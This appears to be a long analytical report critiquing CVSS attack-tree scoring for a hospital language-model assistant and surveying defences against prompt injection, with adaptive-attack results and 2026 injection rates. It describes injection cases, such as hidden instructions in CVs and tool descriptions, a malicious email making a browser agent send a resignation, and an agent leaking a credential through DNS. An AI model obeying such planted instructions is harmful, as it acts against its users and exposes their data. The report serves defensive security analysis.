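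Some of the ratings behind this result are debatable. Rating the hijacked account as requiring low privileges implies that the attacker already has an ordinary account, but someone phishing for a nurse's password has none and needs the nurse to respond. FIRST advises that social engineering attacks usually require no privileges. Rating the leaf that way, with user interaction required, would still give 2.84, because the two factors use the same pair of weights. The distinction would matter later, when an analyst decides which factor a control changes.

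Indirect injection is a clearer case. CVSS counts user interaction as required if a separate user, or a process that a user started, has to take part. A doctor takes part when their question causes the assistant to retrieve an article that an attacker has altered, so the score for that form of indirect injection should be 2.84, not 3.89. The correction leaves the total unchanged only because direct injection is an alternative on the same path. The different preconditions for indirect injection suggest that it should have its own path, which could score at most 6.5 (Medium).

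The assumption about scope has a larger effect. Nagaraja and Bahsi keep scope unchanged because they define all three goals within the assistant's own security domain. But the patient records are in the healthcare platform, which might well have its own administrators and access rules and serve other software too. If an analyst treats the platform as a separate authority, a leak through the language model changes the scope. Under FIRST's formula for changed scope, the same attack with a single high impact would score 8.6. That score, like the ones for indirect injection, is not in the paper.

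### Why most branches score 7.5

Thirteen of the fifteen main branches in the three trees score 7.5. The exceptions are interception of the web session, at 5.9, and prompt flooding, in which an attacker overwhelms the assistant with requests, at 6.5. The 6.5 depends on ratings that Nagaraja and Bahsi derived themselves, because the CVE they chose had no official version 3.1 score.

The paper attributes the clustering to two deliberate choices. It concentrates on attacks that are possible over a network, where complexity is typically low and the attacker needs neither privileges nor a user's help. It also gives each goal one high impact and sets the other two to none. The paper also assumes that no controls are in place and selects scenarios with serious consequences.

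With one high impact and unchanged scope, impact is always 3.60 and exploitability can't exceed 3.89. These choices therefore cap the score at 7.5, which thirteen of the fifteen branches reach.

The aggregation rules also push scores towards that ceiling. The analyst takes the easiest matching CVE for a leaf, then the easiest precondition, then the easiest form of execution, so one leaf scoring 3.89 on each side is usually enough to reach the ceiling. All seven branches of the tree for disrupted access share the same five preconditions, and two of those, poor authentication and unthrottled inputs, score 3.89. The preconditions therefore can't distinguish the branches from one another.

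Some branches may have reached 7.5 because of the connector. On the path for extracting memorised patient records, the scored preconditions are an accessible query interface (3.89), missing rate limits (2.84) and weak output filtering (2.07). The reported path score of 3.89 is possible only if any one of these is enough for the attack. But an attacker who can't query the model can't extract anything from it. If the attack needs the interface and either of the two weaknesses, the preconditions score 2.84 and the base score is 6.5. If it needs all three, the preconditions score 2.07 and the base score is 5.7. Either change would move the path from High to Medium with the same leaf ratings.

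Nagaraja and Bahsi accept that the base scores do little to distinguish attacks. They point out that prompt injection and orchestration errors both score 7.5, although the first depends mainly on compromised user devices and weak prompt handling, and the second on missing integrity checks in the orchestrator. In their view, the useful information is in the tree's structure and in how far a score falls when the designer adds controls.

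That is a fair defence of the trees, but it doesn't help a hospital decide which path to work on first. The cruder method in Nagaraja and Bahsi's workshop paper is more useful for this. It rates impact on a five-point scale from no clinical harm to life-threatening harm, so misdiagnosis of a critical illness ranks well above a mix-up between two patients. CVSS 3.1 has no such scale. A fatal dose and a less dangerous error can both count as a high loss of integrity, and FIRST places threats to life outside the standard's scope.

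### Problems with the majority rule

More options should never make an attacker worse off, because the attacker can ignore the new ones. The majority rule breaks this principle. The following example uses only Nagaraja and Bahsi's rules and scores, though they do not give it themselves.

Suppose the only way to reach the prompt channel is to hijack a user's machine, which scores 3.89 and has low complexity. The execution step then has the same score and complexity. The path score is also 3.89, and the base score is 7.5.

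Now suppose the analyst discovers that an attacker can also intercept the web session, which scores 2.22 and has high complexity. The results change as follows:

- E(P) remains 3.89, because the attacker still prefers the hijacked machine.
- One precondition has low complexity and the other high, so there is a tie, and the execution step gets high complexity.
- E(V*) falls to 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22.
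- The path score is min(3.89, 2.22) = 2.22, and the base score falls from 7.5 to 5.9.

The system now has another weakness and the original attack works as before, but the rating has dropped from High to Medium. If the hospital then made interception impossible and the analyst removed that leaf, the rating would go back to High.

The same rule makes the result depend on how finely the analyst divides the leaves. The full prompt-injection path has four low-complexity preconditions and one high-complexity precondition, interception. An analyst could reasonably split interception into four leaves, for a public wireless network, a home router, an internet provider and a forged certificate. If all four were rated high, the low and high ratings would tie at four each, and the path's score would fall from 3.89 to 2.22 even though nothing about the assistant had changed.

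Ties make the problem worse. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat them as high complexity, which lowers the score. They call this choice "conservative", but a conservative assumption in risk assessment normally errs towards overstating the danger. In the example above, treating the tie as low complexity would have kept the path at 3.89. They also seem to have forgotten the rule in one of their illustrations, where they describe a split of one low and one high as "tie-free".

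Another of their examples shows how this could mislead a designer. A control raises the complexity of one of two low-complexity preconditions. The tie then makes the execution step high complexity, which lowers its score from 2.84 to 1.62 under the CVSS weights. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that a foothold that is harder to get usually leaves the attacker in a less favourable position. But the attacker can still use the other precondition, which is as easy as before, and will meet no new obstacle after getting in.

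The rule can also err in the opposite direction, because it replaces the execution step's own complexity. For example, an exploit might score 2.22 because it works only under rare conditions. If most of the preconditions are easy, such as stealing a poorly protected password, the rule changes the exploit's complexity to low and raises its score to 3.89, even though the rare conditions are no more common than before.

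All of these problems come from averaging over routes that an attacker would use one at a time. A better rule would score each precondition and the execution step that follows from it, take the lower of the two as the route's score, and give the path the highest route score. With the hijacked machine and the intercepted session, the first route scores 3.89 and the second 2.22, so the path stays at 3.89. Under this rule, adding a route can raise the path's score but can't lower it. The published baseline for prompt injection would still be 3.89, since its majority was four to one, but the two rules would start to give different scores when controls change the complexity ratings.

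### What the minimum leaves out

Taking the minimum for AND and SAND doesn't account for difficulty that builds up along a path. An attack that needs one step scoring 2.22 gets the same score as an attack that needs three such steps. But if each step independently had a 50% chance of success, the three-step attack would succeed only one time in eight.

Schneier avoids this by adding costs, so that three steps at $10,000 each cost $30,000. Exploitability scores can't be added this way because a higher score means an easier attack, so a sum would make long paths look easier than short ones. Multiplying them makes no sense either, since they are not probabilities. To measure accumulated difficulty, an analyst would need a different quantity at the leaves, such as cost or chance of success, and would have to estimate it without published CVSS ratings.

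The minimum is still defensible as an upper limit on how easy a path is, because no path is easier than its hardest necessary step. Unlike the tie rule, it errs on the safe side. However, it can give a long, laborious attack the same score as a short one, which is a weakness in a method for comparing attack paths.

### Whether CVSS can separate attacks on language models

The clustering at 7.5 has a precedent. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (December 2024), Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether CVSS and three other rating systems could tell adversarial attacks apart. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, model extraction and data poisoning. Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, rated every attack, and the researchers combined the ratings and checked the reasoning behind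 them.

Because CVSS ratings are categories, the researchers measured their spread by entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same rating and rises as the ratings become more varied. They found little variation between attacks and concluded that many of the factors don't suit attacks on language models. Factors with a fixed set of context-specific values, like those in CVSS, were worst at separating the attacks, and more general factors were better. They suggest the fit is poor partly because the rating systems were built for technical flaws in software and networks, whereas these attacks often manipulate a model's decisions.

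A weakness of the method is that similar scores might mean either that CVSS can't distinguish the attacks or that the AI systems tended to give the same answer each time. Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their procedure on nine known vulnerabilities, and its CVSS ratings fully matched the official ones for seven. But those vulnerabilities dated from 2014 to 2019 and their scores were public, so the AI systems may have seen them in training. That makes the matches weaker evidence of how well the systems would rate a new kind of attack.

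Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the finding concerns individual attacks in isolation. They expect CVSS to provide "meaningful differentiation" once an analyst has combined the attacks into paths through a whole system. Their own baseline doesn't support this, since thirteen of the fifteen paths have the same score. They later concede much of the point, writing that CVSS 3.1 can't directly represent costs that multiply with each request, tools that call one another in a loop, or traces that one customer's queries leave for another on a shared model. Forcing these into the four factors makes different attacks look alike.

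### What version 4.0 would change

Nagaraja and Bahsi chose CVSS version 3.1 because most of the CVEs they needed had official ratings in it, and they propose moving to version 4.0 later. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) splits the old attack complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers only the security measures that an attacker has to evade. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that arise from how the system is deployed and run, such as the attacker having to win a race between two processes or hold a position on the network between the user and the server.

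Intercepting the web session would count as an attack requirement instead of adding to complexity, because the attacker needs to get between the user and the assistant. Complexity would be low unless the attacker also had to defeat a protection. In the earlier example with two routes, both preconditions would then have low complexity, so there would be no tie and the path would keep its top exploitability score. The majority rule would still be faulty, because any precondition that required the attacker to evade a security measure could change the result of the vote in the same way.

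The new metric also overlaps with preconditions. An analyst would have to either give a deployment condition its own leaf or include it in the rating of the execution step, because doing both would count it twice. Misconfigurations would need their own leaves in any case, since FIRST still tells analysts to assume that the system has whatever configuration the attack needs.

Two other changes in version 4.0 would suit the healthcare assistant. It now classes user interaction as passive or active, which would distinguish a doctor whose ordinary question triggers a tampered article from one who is tricked into pasting in an attacker's text. It also rates effects on other systems separately and includes human safety among them, so a dangerous prescription no longer has to count only as a loss of integrity.

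Moving to version 4.0 would take more work than Nagaraja and Bahsi suggest. They describe it as a straightforward matter of replacing the weights at the leaves and keeping the rules for combining them, but version 4.0 has no exploitability formula that multiplies the factors. It scores groups of rating combinations, with impact already included, so an analyst would first need a new way to score how easy a single step is.

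## Controls that block access to the attack surface

An access-blocking control makes a precondition harder to satisfy, so that the attacker does not reach the attack surface. It differs from other controls in that it has no effect on an attacker who is already there. For example, if someone sits down at a nurse's computer with the healthcare assistant open and the nurse logged in, a hardware login key does not stop them, because the nurse has already used it. The key is therefore an access-blocking control. A filter that rewrites suspicious prompts would still hinder this person, so it belongs to another class.

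Whether an attacker has reached the point of attack can depend on where the analyst places it. Anyone with an account has reached the text box, but a receptionist with an account may still be far from reaching the function that changes prescriptions.

### Five routes to the prompt channel

The prompt-injection path has five alternative preconditions, and Nagaraja and Bahsi propose controls for each. They treat a control as a change to one of the CVSS factors and recalculate the exploitability score. They give each control a cost level from 1 to 4. Level 1 is a small configuration change by one engineer, level 2 adds a light service or software library, level 3 takes several teams and causes users noticeable friction, and level 4 is an organisation-wide programme.

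| Route | Control | Factor changed | Exploitability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked account | Strong multi-factor authentication | Privileges, low to high | 2.84 → 1.23 | 3 |
| | Short-lived session tokens as well | Complexity, low to high | 1.23 → 0.71 | 2 |
| Hijacked machine | Malware detection and a hardened operating system | Complexity, low to high | 3.89 → 2.22 | 2 |
| | Device binding as well | Privileges, none to low | 2.22 → 1.62 | 3 |
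| Malicious user | Role restrictions | Privileges, low to high | 2.84 → 1.23 | 2 |
| Stolen API key | Narrowly scoped keys | Privileges, low to high | 2.07 → 0.90 | 2 |
| Intercepted session | Encrypted connection with certificate pinning | Privileges, none to low | 2.22 → 1.62 | 2 |
| | Mutual authentication | Privileges, low to high | 1.62 → 0.71 | 3 |

Strong multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a hardware key that works only with the genuine login page, so an attacker who has phished the password still can't log in. Short-lived tokens protect the session after login, because a stolen token works only until it expires, which can be within minutes.

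The choice of factor is partly a convention, because a rating of high privileges implies that the attacker must be an administrator, which a login key doesn't really require. If the analyst rated the key as raising complexity instead, the hijacked account would score 1.62, not 1.23. The score also depends on the initial rating. Under the alternative rating for phishing (no privileges, but user interaction required), the key would give 0.90 if it raised privileges to high and 1.62 if it raised complexity.

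Device binding ties a session to a cryptographic key on a registered device, and the system can check the device's condition at the same time. Binding stops an attacker from copying the nurse's session to another computer, but it doesn't protect against malware on the nurse's own computer, which is the registered device. The condition check might catch that malware.

Role restrictions keep ordinary accounts from using high-impact clinical functions, and a narrowly scoped key permits only a few operations. A malicious nurse can still type into the system, and a thief can still use a stolen key for the operations it permits. These controls block access only if the restricted function is the point of attack, but they also limit the damage an attacker can do.

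The last two controls in the table deal with interception. Encryption prevents someone on the network from reading or altering the traffic, and with certificate pinning the application accepts only certificates specified in advance, so it rejects forged ones. Under mutual authentication, both the client and the server have to present certificates. This takes more work because the client certificates have to be issued, renewed and revoked.

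Nagaraja and Bahsi give no credit for rotating API keys frequently or keeping them in a protected store. They reason that these measures shorten the time an attacker can use a key but don't make it harder to use the key successfully once. However, they do credit short-lived tokens, which also work by shortening the time available. A protected store also makes a key harder to steal, so it counts as an access-blocking control even if its score doesn't change.

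### Closing one route or all of them

In scenario S1, the hospital hardens only the easiest route, the hijacked machine. That route's score falls from 3.89 to 1.62, but the path's score falls only to 2.84 because the attacker can hijack an account instead. The base score falls from 7.5 to 6.5, at cost level 3.

In scenario S2, the hospital hardens all five routes, using every control in the table except mutual authentication. The easiest routes are then the hijacked machine and the intercepted session, both at 1.62, so the path scores 1.62 and the base score is 5.3. Nagaraja and Bahsi put the cost at levels 2 to 3.

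They report only the two end points, but their scores also show what happens in between. The table below adds controls one route at a time. It leaves out short-lived tokens, which don't affect the final result because the login key has already lowered the hijacked account's score below 1.62.

| Control added | Easiest route left | Path exploitability | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hijacked machine | 3.89 | 7.5 |
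| Malware detection and device binding (S1) | Hijacked account or malicious user | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Multi-factor authentication | Malicious user | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Role restrictions | Intercepted session | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Encryption with certificate pinning | Stolen API key | 2.07 | 5.7 |
| Narrowly scoped keys | Hijacked machine or intercepted session | 1.62 | 5.3 |

When preconditions are alternatives, the attacker uses the easiest one left, so the hospital has to block them all. Multi-factor authentication has a cost level of 3 and seems to achieve nothing in this table, because a malicious user can attack as easily as someone with a stolen account. Its benefit appears only when role restrictions are also in place.

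The login key still helps against outsiders. The calculation assumes that one attacker can choose any of the five routes, but a criminal abroad can't use the route open to a malicious nurse at the hospital. If the analyst assumes the attacker starts as an outsider and removes the malicious user from the tree, adding the login key lowers the path's score from 2.84 to 2.22. A hospital that worries mainly about outsiders should therefore score them separately.

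The scores also make some poor substitutions look acceptable. Using short-lived tokens without the login key would bring the hijacked account's score to 1.62, low enough for S2's result, at one cost level lower. But an attacker who has the password can log in again whenever a token expires.

Nagaraja and Bahsi name only device binding as the control on the hijacked machine, but the score of 1.62 also includes the higher complexity they attribute to malware detection. With device binding alone, that route would score 2.84 and S2 would end at 6.5, no better than S1. The cost levels listed for the scenarios, 3 for S1 and 2 to 3 for S2, are those of individual controls rather than totals, so hardening five routes looks no more expensive than hardening one.

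The same pattern holds for the orchestrator. Hardening its authentication and shared memory lowers the attack path's score from 3.89 to 2.84. When the operator also signs the orchestrator's files and verifies the signatures, the score falls to 1.62.

### When the attacker needs every condition

An attack that needs several preconditions at once is easier to block, because the defender only has to remove one of them. Model poisoning, for example, needs access to the training data, a scheduled retraining and weak filtering.

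The workshop paper by Nagaraja and Bahsi joins these conditions with AND, while their later paper lists them with "or". The later paper does use poisoning to illustrate the AND connector, but with two other conditions, a model trained on sensitive patient records and exposed access to the model. Those fit the extraction of training data better than poisoning. Nagaraja and Bahsi's scoring rules also treat a path's preconditions as alternatives by default, so an analyst who follows the rules mechanically will get joint conditions wrong.

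Whether the preconditions are joined by AND or OR affects which controls the hospital should buy. Suppose all three conditions score 3.89, and restricting access to the training pipeline lowers the score for that condition to 1.62. With AND, the preconditions together then score 1.62. With OR, they still score 3.89, so the analyst would recommend buying two more controls that the hospital may not need.

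The hospital can choose which condition to remove based on cost and reliability. Stopping retraining is simple and prevents any further poisoning, but the model then can't learn from new cases, and if it has already been poisoned, it stays poisoned. If the hospital restricts who can change the training data, the staff who need to change it could still poison it. Filtering works only if the filter can recognise a corrupt example, which is difficult when the example looks like an ordinary patient record.

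Neither access restrictions nor filters are perfect, so a hospital that keeps retraining has good reason to use both. However, the scoring method counts only the stronger of the two.

If the analyst leaves an alternative route out of the tree, the attacker can still use it, so the path is easier than its score suggests. Overlooking a joint condition has the opposite effect and makes the attack look easier than it is. Showing that every alternative is closed therefore takes a much more thorough search than showing that one necessary condition is gone.

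### Models, training data and tools

The same class of control protects other parts of AI systems. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE framework for securing AI-enabled systems, matches threats to controls from NIST's catalogue and describes the risk that remains once they are in place.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Restricting who can read the stored weights makes theft harder, and restricting who can change them prevents attackers from corrupting or replacing the model. Kressel and colleagues treat write access as the main concern when the danger is losing a model. These restrictions don't stop insiders who have legitimate access. An attacker may also learn how a model works from academic papers or from its routine use, without seeing the weights.

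Signatures add a second barrier against replacement. The operator signs the approved model file with a private key, and the system loads a file only if the signature matches. Without the key, an attacker who can write to the storage can delete the model but can't substitute another one. Signing doesn't protect against poisoning, because the hospital's own pipeline would train on the corrupt data and then sign the resulting model.

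Even when a model's weights are secure, an attacker who can query it can study the answers to learn about its structure and behaviour, or try to extract its training data. Closing the query interface to outsiders would keep them from doing either. A hospital can do that for a research model that five people use, but for a public assistant it can only require patients to log in, and as Kressel and colleagues note, authorised users may abuse their access.

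Most organisations get their models, and often their training data, from suppliers they also have to vet. Models are harder to check than ordinary software. Kressel and colleagues describe them as essentially opaque and say buyers have little or no way to determine the risks of running one. A buyer can check where a model came from and whether it has changed since, but an attacker may have compromised a trusted supplier without the supplier noticing.

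Agents (language models connected to tools) also need vetted tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. When an agent starts, it loads a description of each tool written by the tool's supplier. A malicious supplier can hide instructions in this description, and they reach the model before the user types anything. Refusing to connect the tool would help against this attack, while login checks on users would not, because the instructions come from the supplier.

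It is uncertain how common such instructions are. Chu cites a preprint that found them in 5% of the tool servers it examined, but advises treating the figure as preliminary. In one documented case, a compromised email server for agents added a hidden recipient to outgoing messages, so an attacker received copies for an extended period before anyone noticed.

Approving a tool once is not enough if the supplier can change it later. The operator could pin the approved version, including its description, and review every update. A signature would show that the description came from the supplier unchanged, but a dishonest supplier can sign a malicious description.

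Mutual authentication between agents has a similar weakness. It proves which agent sent a message, but not that the agent is still working for its operator. Chu points out that a compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others through its normal interface, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the connection.

### Inputs that a system has to accept

Some attack surfaces can't be closed because the system exists to process untrusted input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The candidate has no direct access to the system, so stronger authentication would make no difference. The recruiter could refuse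 CVs from strangers, but that would exclude almost all candidates.

Indirect prompt injection often works this way. In one case Chu describes, attacker-controlled text in a software project's files made the coding assistant GitHub Copilot run arbitrary commands on the computer during routine work. The text could be in the documentation of a package the project used. Blocking a coding assistant from reading project files would prevent this attack, but it would also make the assistant of little use to a programmer.

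A browser agent has an even larger attack surface. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that clicks and types in the user's browser, and calls the surface where it may encounter untrusted instructions "effectively unbounded". That surface includes emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and any web page. In one attack found by OpenAI's automated testing, the user's inbox contained a malicious email. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

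Users can still limit the agent's access, and OpenAI recommends using it without logging in to websites when the task allows it. An agent that is not logged in to the user's email can't read the malicious message. Attackers can still use public web pages, but the agent then has fewer accounts to misuse.

The healthcare assistant has the same problem, and the S2 score doesn't reflect it. None of the controls in S2 affects someone who edits a public medical article and never logs in. If indirect injection is scored as a separate path, its exploitability can still reach 2.84, making it easier to exploit than any route that S2 hardened. The hospital's overall score for prompt injection could therefore be 6.5 after S2, the same as after S1.

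The hospital can reduce this surface by letting the assistant retrieve only articles that a clinician has approved. It can't restrict patient messages or referral letters from other hospitals in this way, because the assistant has to read them. For such systems, David C recommends concentrating on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, instead of only trying to keep malicious content away from it.

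## Controls that make exploitation harder

Exploit-hardening controls make the execution step harder. A control belongs to this class if it lowers the chance that an attack works even after the attacker has reached the attack surface, with a prompt in the text box or a hidden instruction in an article that the assistant is about to read. A filter that rewrites suspicious prompts qualifies, but a login key doesn't because it only restricts who can reach the attack surface.

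The execution step includes what the system does under the attacker's influence, so a check that blocks a prescription change after the model has generated the request is also an exploit-hardening control.

Most of these controls let some attempts through. Google DeepMind (2025) trains its Gemini models to ignore injected instructions, and describes the goal as making attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex", since no model is completely immune. The natural measure of such controls is the attackers' success rate, but it means little without knowing how many attempts they had and how much they knew about the defence.

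### Controls on what the model reads

Normalisation converts disguised text, such as words spelled with look-alike letters, to a standard form, and paraphrasing rewords the text. Both tend to break attacks that depend on exact wording. They don't stop an instruction written in plain prose, because a faithful paraphrase keeps its meaning. Paraphrasing can also introduce errors, and in a hospital it could drop a "not" or a decimal point from a referral letter.

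Another control separates instructions from data. The program that assembles the prompt can put the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved text in different fields, with markers between them. One version, spotlighting, marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of it.

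The model still receives all this as one stream of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text, which works because SQL has a grammar that software can enforce. Ordinary language has no such grammar, so a marker in a prompt is only a hint to the model.

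Developers can also train a model to rank the sources of its instructions, with the operator above the user and the user above any retrieved document. This ranking is a learned tendency and can fail. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model with such a ranking, in which existing attacks had success scores of 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on two benchmarks.

Detectors work outside the main model. A detector is usually a smaller model, trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, that checks text on the way in or out. If it flags something, the system returns a standard refusal. The operator has to decide how strict to make the detector, because a legitimate message can look a lot like an injection, as when a patient writes "ignore what I told you yesterday about my dose".

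The detector Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't return the key, the text has probably redirected it. MELON, another detector, runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless summarising task the second time. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the retrieved text, since the second run didn't include the user's request.

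### Controls in the orchestrator

In the orchestrator, controls can act on tasks and messages, so they don't have to judge wording. Nagaraja and Bahsi propose several:

- A **task allowlist** names the tasks that the orchestrator may run. If the list for answering questions contains only translation, record lookup and knowledge-base search, an injected task that changes a prescription won't run.
- A **sequence check** compares the order of the steps with an approved plan. The plan might permit a prescription change only after an allergy check, for example.
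- With **signed hand-offs**, each stage signs the data it passes on, and the next stage rejects anything that has changed on the way. External tools can sign their answers too, which stops an impostor from standing in for the real translator.

Nagaraja and Bahsi also accept checksums for the hand-offs. A checksum is a short number that anyone can compute from the data, so an attacker who can overwrite both the data and its checksum will get past the check, whereas forging a signature requires the key.

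An allowlist doesn't help when the harmful action is on it. The maintenance agent that copied a secret credential into a public DNS record used two operations that its job required. Signatures also don't help when a genuine source contains false information, since a knowledge base with a false dose in it will still produce a valid signature for that dose. Chu argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another layer.

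### Scores for hardening the execution step

Nagaraja and Bahsi score these controls in two scenarios. In S3, the operator hardens only the execution step. In S4, the operator hardens both the preconditions and the execution step. The table compares these scenarios with S2, where the operator hardens only the preconditions.

| Path | Scenario | Preconditions | Execution step | Path exploitability | Base score | Cost |
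|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No controls | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| | S2 | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| | S3 | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| | S4 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Orchestration errors | No controls | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| | S2 | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| | S3 | 3.89 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| | S4 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

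For prompt injection, S3 combines normalisation, separate fields for instructions and data, and rules that block explicit attempts to override instructions. Nagaraja and Bahsi model each control as raising attack complexity to high. Because CVSS has only two ratings for complexity, the first control the hospital installs lowers the score from 3.89 to 2.22, and the others don't lower it further. Separate fields alone would achieve the same reduction at cost level 1.

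S4 adds human approval for high-impact actions, which lowers the execution step to 1.62 because someone other than the attacker now has to take part. The path score is no better than in S2 because the preconditions were already at 1.62. By the same formula, human approval without the other guardrails would leave the execution step at 2.84. The method therefore rates field markers as more effective than a doctor's approval, which is hard to believe.

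The execution score in S2 is also odd. S2 has no guardrails, but its score is 2.22 because the majority rule copies high complexity from the hardened preconditions. If the hospital added all of S3's guardrails to S2, no number in that row would change.

On the orchestration path, S3 does as well as S2 and S4. Allowlists, sequence checks and signatures make the attack more complex and require a verified identity, which together lower the execution step's score to 1.62. An operator who can't easily rebuild the orchestrator's authentication could therefore get the same score from runtime checks, perhaps at a slightly lower cost.

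### Whether a second layer is wasted

The path score is the lower of the two sides' scores, so once one side is harder, work on the other lowers the path score only if it brings that side's score below the first's. Nagaraja and Bahsi regard this as an advantage because it keeps an organisation from "double-paying" for controls. They would still add human approval for other reasons, such as governance.

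The advice is essentially to choose one side and complete its controls, but working on both can also lower a path's score. In S1, which hardens only one precondition, the path scores 2.84, and adding S3's guardrails would reduce that to 2.22.

That conclusion comes from the minimum rule, and it fails if the two layers fail independently. Suppose that without controls an attacker has a 90% chance of reaching the prompt channel and, once there, a 90% chance that the injection works:

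| Controls | Chance of reaching the channel | Chance that the injection then works | Chance of both | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Access controls | 20% | 90% | 18% | 20% |
| Access controls and guardrails | 20% | 20% | 4% | 20% |

The guardrails cut the attacker's chance of success from 18% to 4%, but the minimum stays at 20%. A hospital that followed the bottleneck argument would therefore reject a control that stops more than three-quarters of the remaining attacks.

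The layers may not be independent. If everyone who gets past the access controls is an expert who also beats the guardrails every time, the attacker's chance of success stays at 20% and the minimum is right. The minimum is an upper limit, so using it assumes the worst possible dependence. This seems too pessimistic for a login check and a prompt filter, since stealing a password and wording a prompt take different skills.

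Two controls of the same kind can fail together, because a prompt that fools one detector is fairly likely to fool another with similar training. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested defences against attackers who adapted to them, and found that attacks still got through when several detectors were combined.

A second layer of protection can stop most of the attacks that get past the first. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against its Claude Opus 4.8 model in a coding setting, and on 2.09% after the company switched on additional safeguards. Both layers protect the execution step, so this is only indirect evidence about combining guardrails with access controls.

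The second layer provides less protection when an attacker can try repeatedly. Someone who has stolen a password doesn't have to steal it again for each prompt. If every prompt has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 89%, and the chance of completing the whole path rises from 4% to about 18%. The guardrail then gives the hospital little more than extra time and a series of failed prompts that somebody might notice. VentureBeat also reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, where attackers had broken through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

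Doctored articles are a better reason to use controls on both sides. If the analyst scores indirect injection separately, S2 leaves it at 2.84 and the overall base score at 6.5. Guardrails apply to the article as well as to typed prompts. If they raised attack complexity to high, indirect injection would score 1.62 and the overall base score would fall to 5.3. These figures are not in the paper, but they follow from its rules, and by them guardrails improve on S2 even with the minimum rule in place.

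### Results when attackers adapt

Researchers long tested these defences with fixed attacks written before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it succeeds. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. Ten target prompt injection, and two target jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules.

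Most of the twelve had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the material a tool-using assistant reads, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had reported 2%. Adaptive attacks did far better:

| Defence | Type | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
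|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Separating or repeating trusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Detector with a secret | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

StruQ, another training method, failed in every case tested, and so did Data Sentinel. In a separate competition with more than 500 participants, people collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of them.

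Spotlighting works much like the separate fields that lower the execution score from 3.89 to 2.22 in S3. That drop looks too large for a control that a determined attacker defeats more than 95% of the time. CVSS scores are not probabilities, so the two numbers don't strictly contradict each other, but a hospital that used only the markers would have much less protection than the score implies.

The success rates also don't show which defence is best, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and their automated attack on the detectors could see each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker often can't. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and did not try to measure how much effort that takes. A buyer would want to know the effort when a control is meant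 to make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited defence against unsophisticated attacks.

### Injection rates for models in 2026

Developers now publish the rates at which prompt injections succeed in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a benchmark of indirect injections in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. The 15-attempt figure was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios when Opus 5 worked in the browser through Anthropic's own software.

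These are large improvements, though a developer reporting on its own product has an interest in the result. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios fairly represent what attackers will try.

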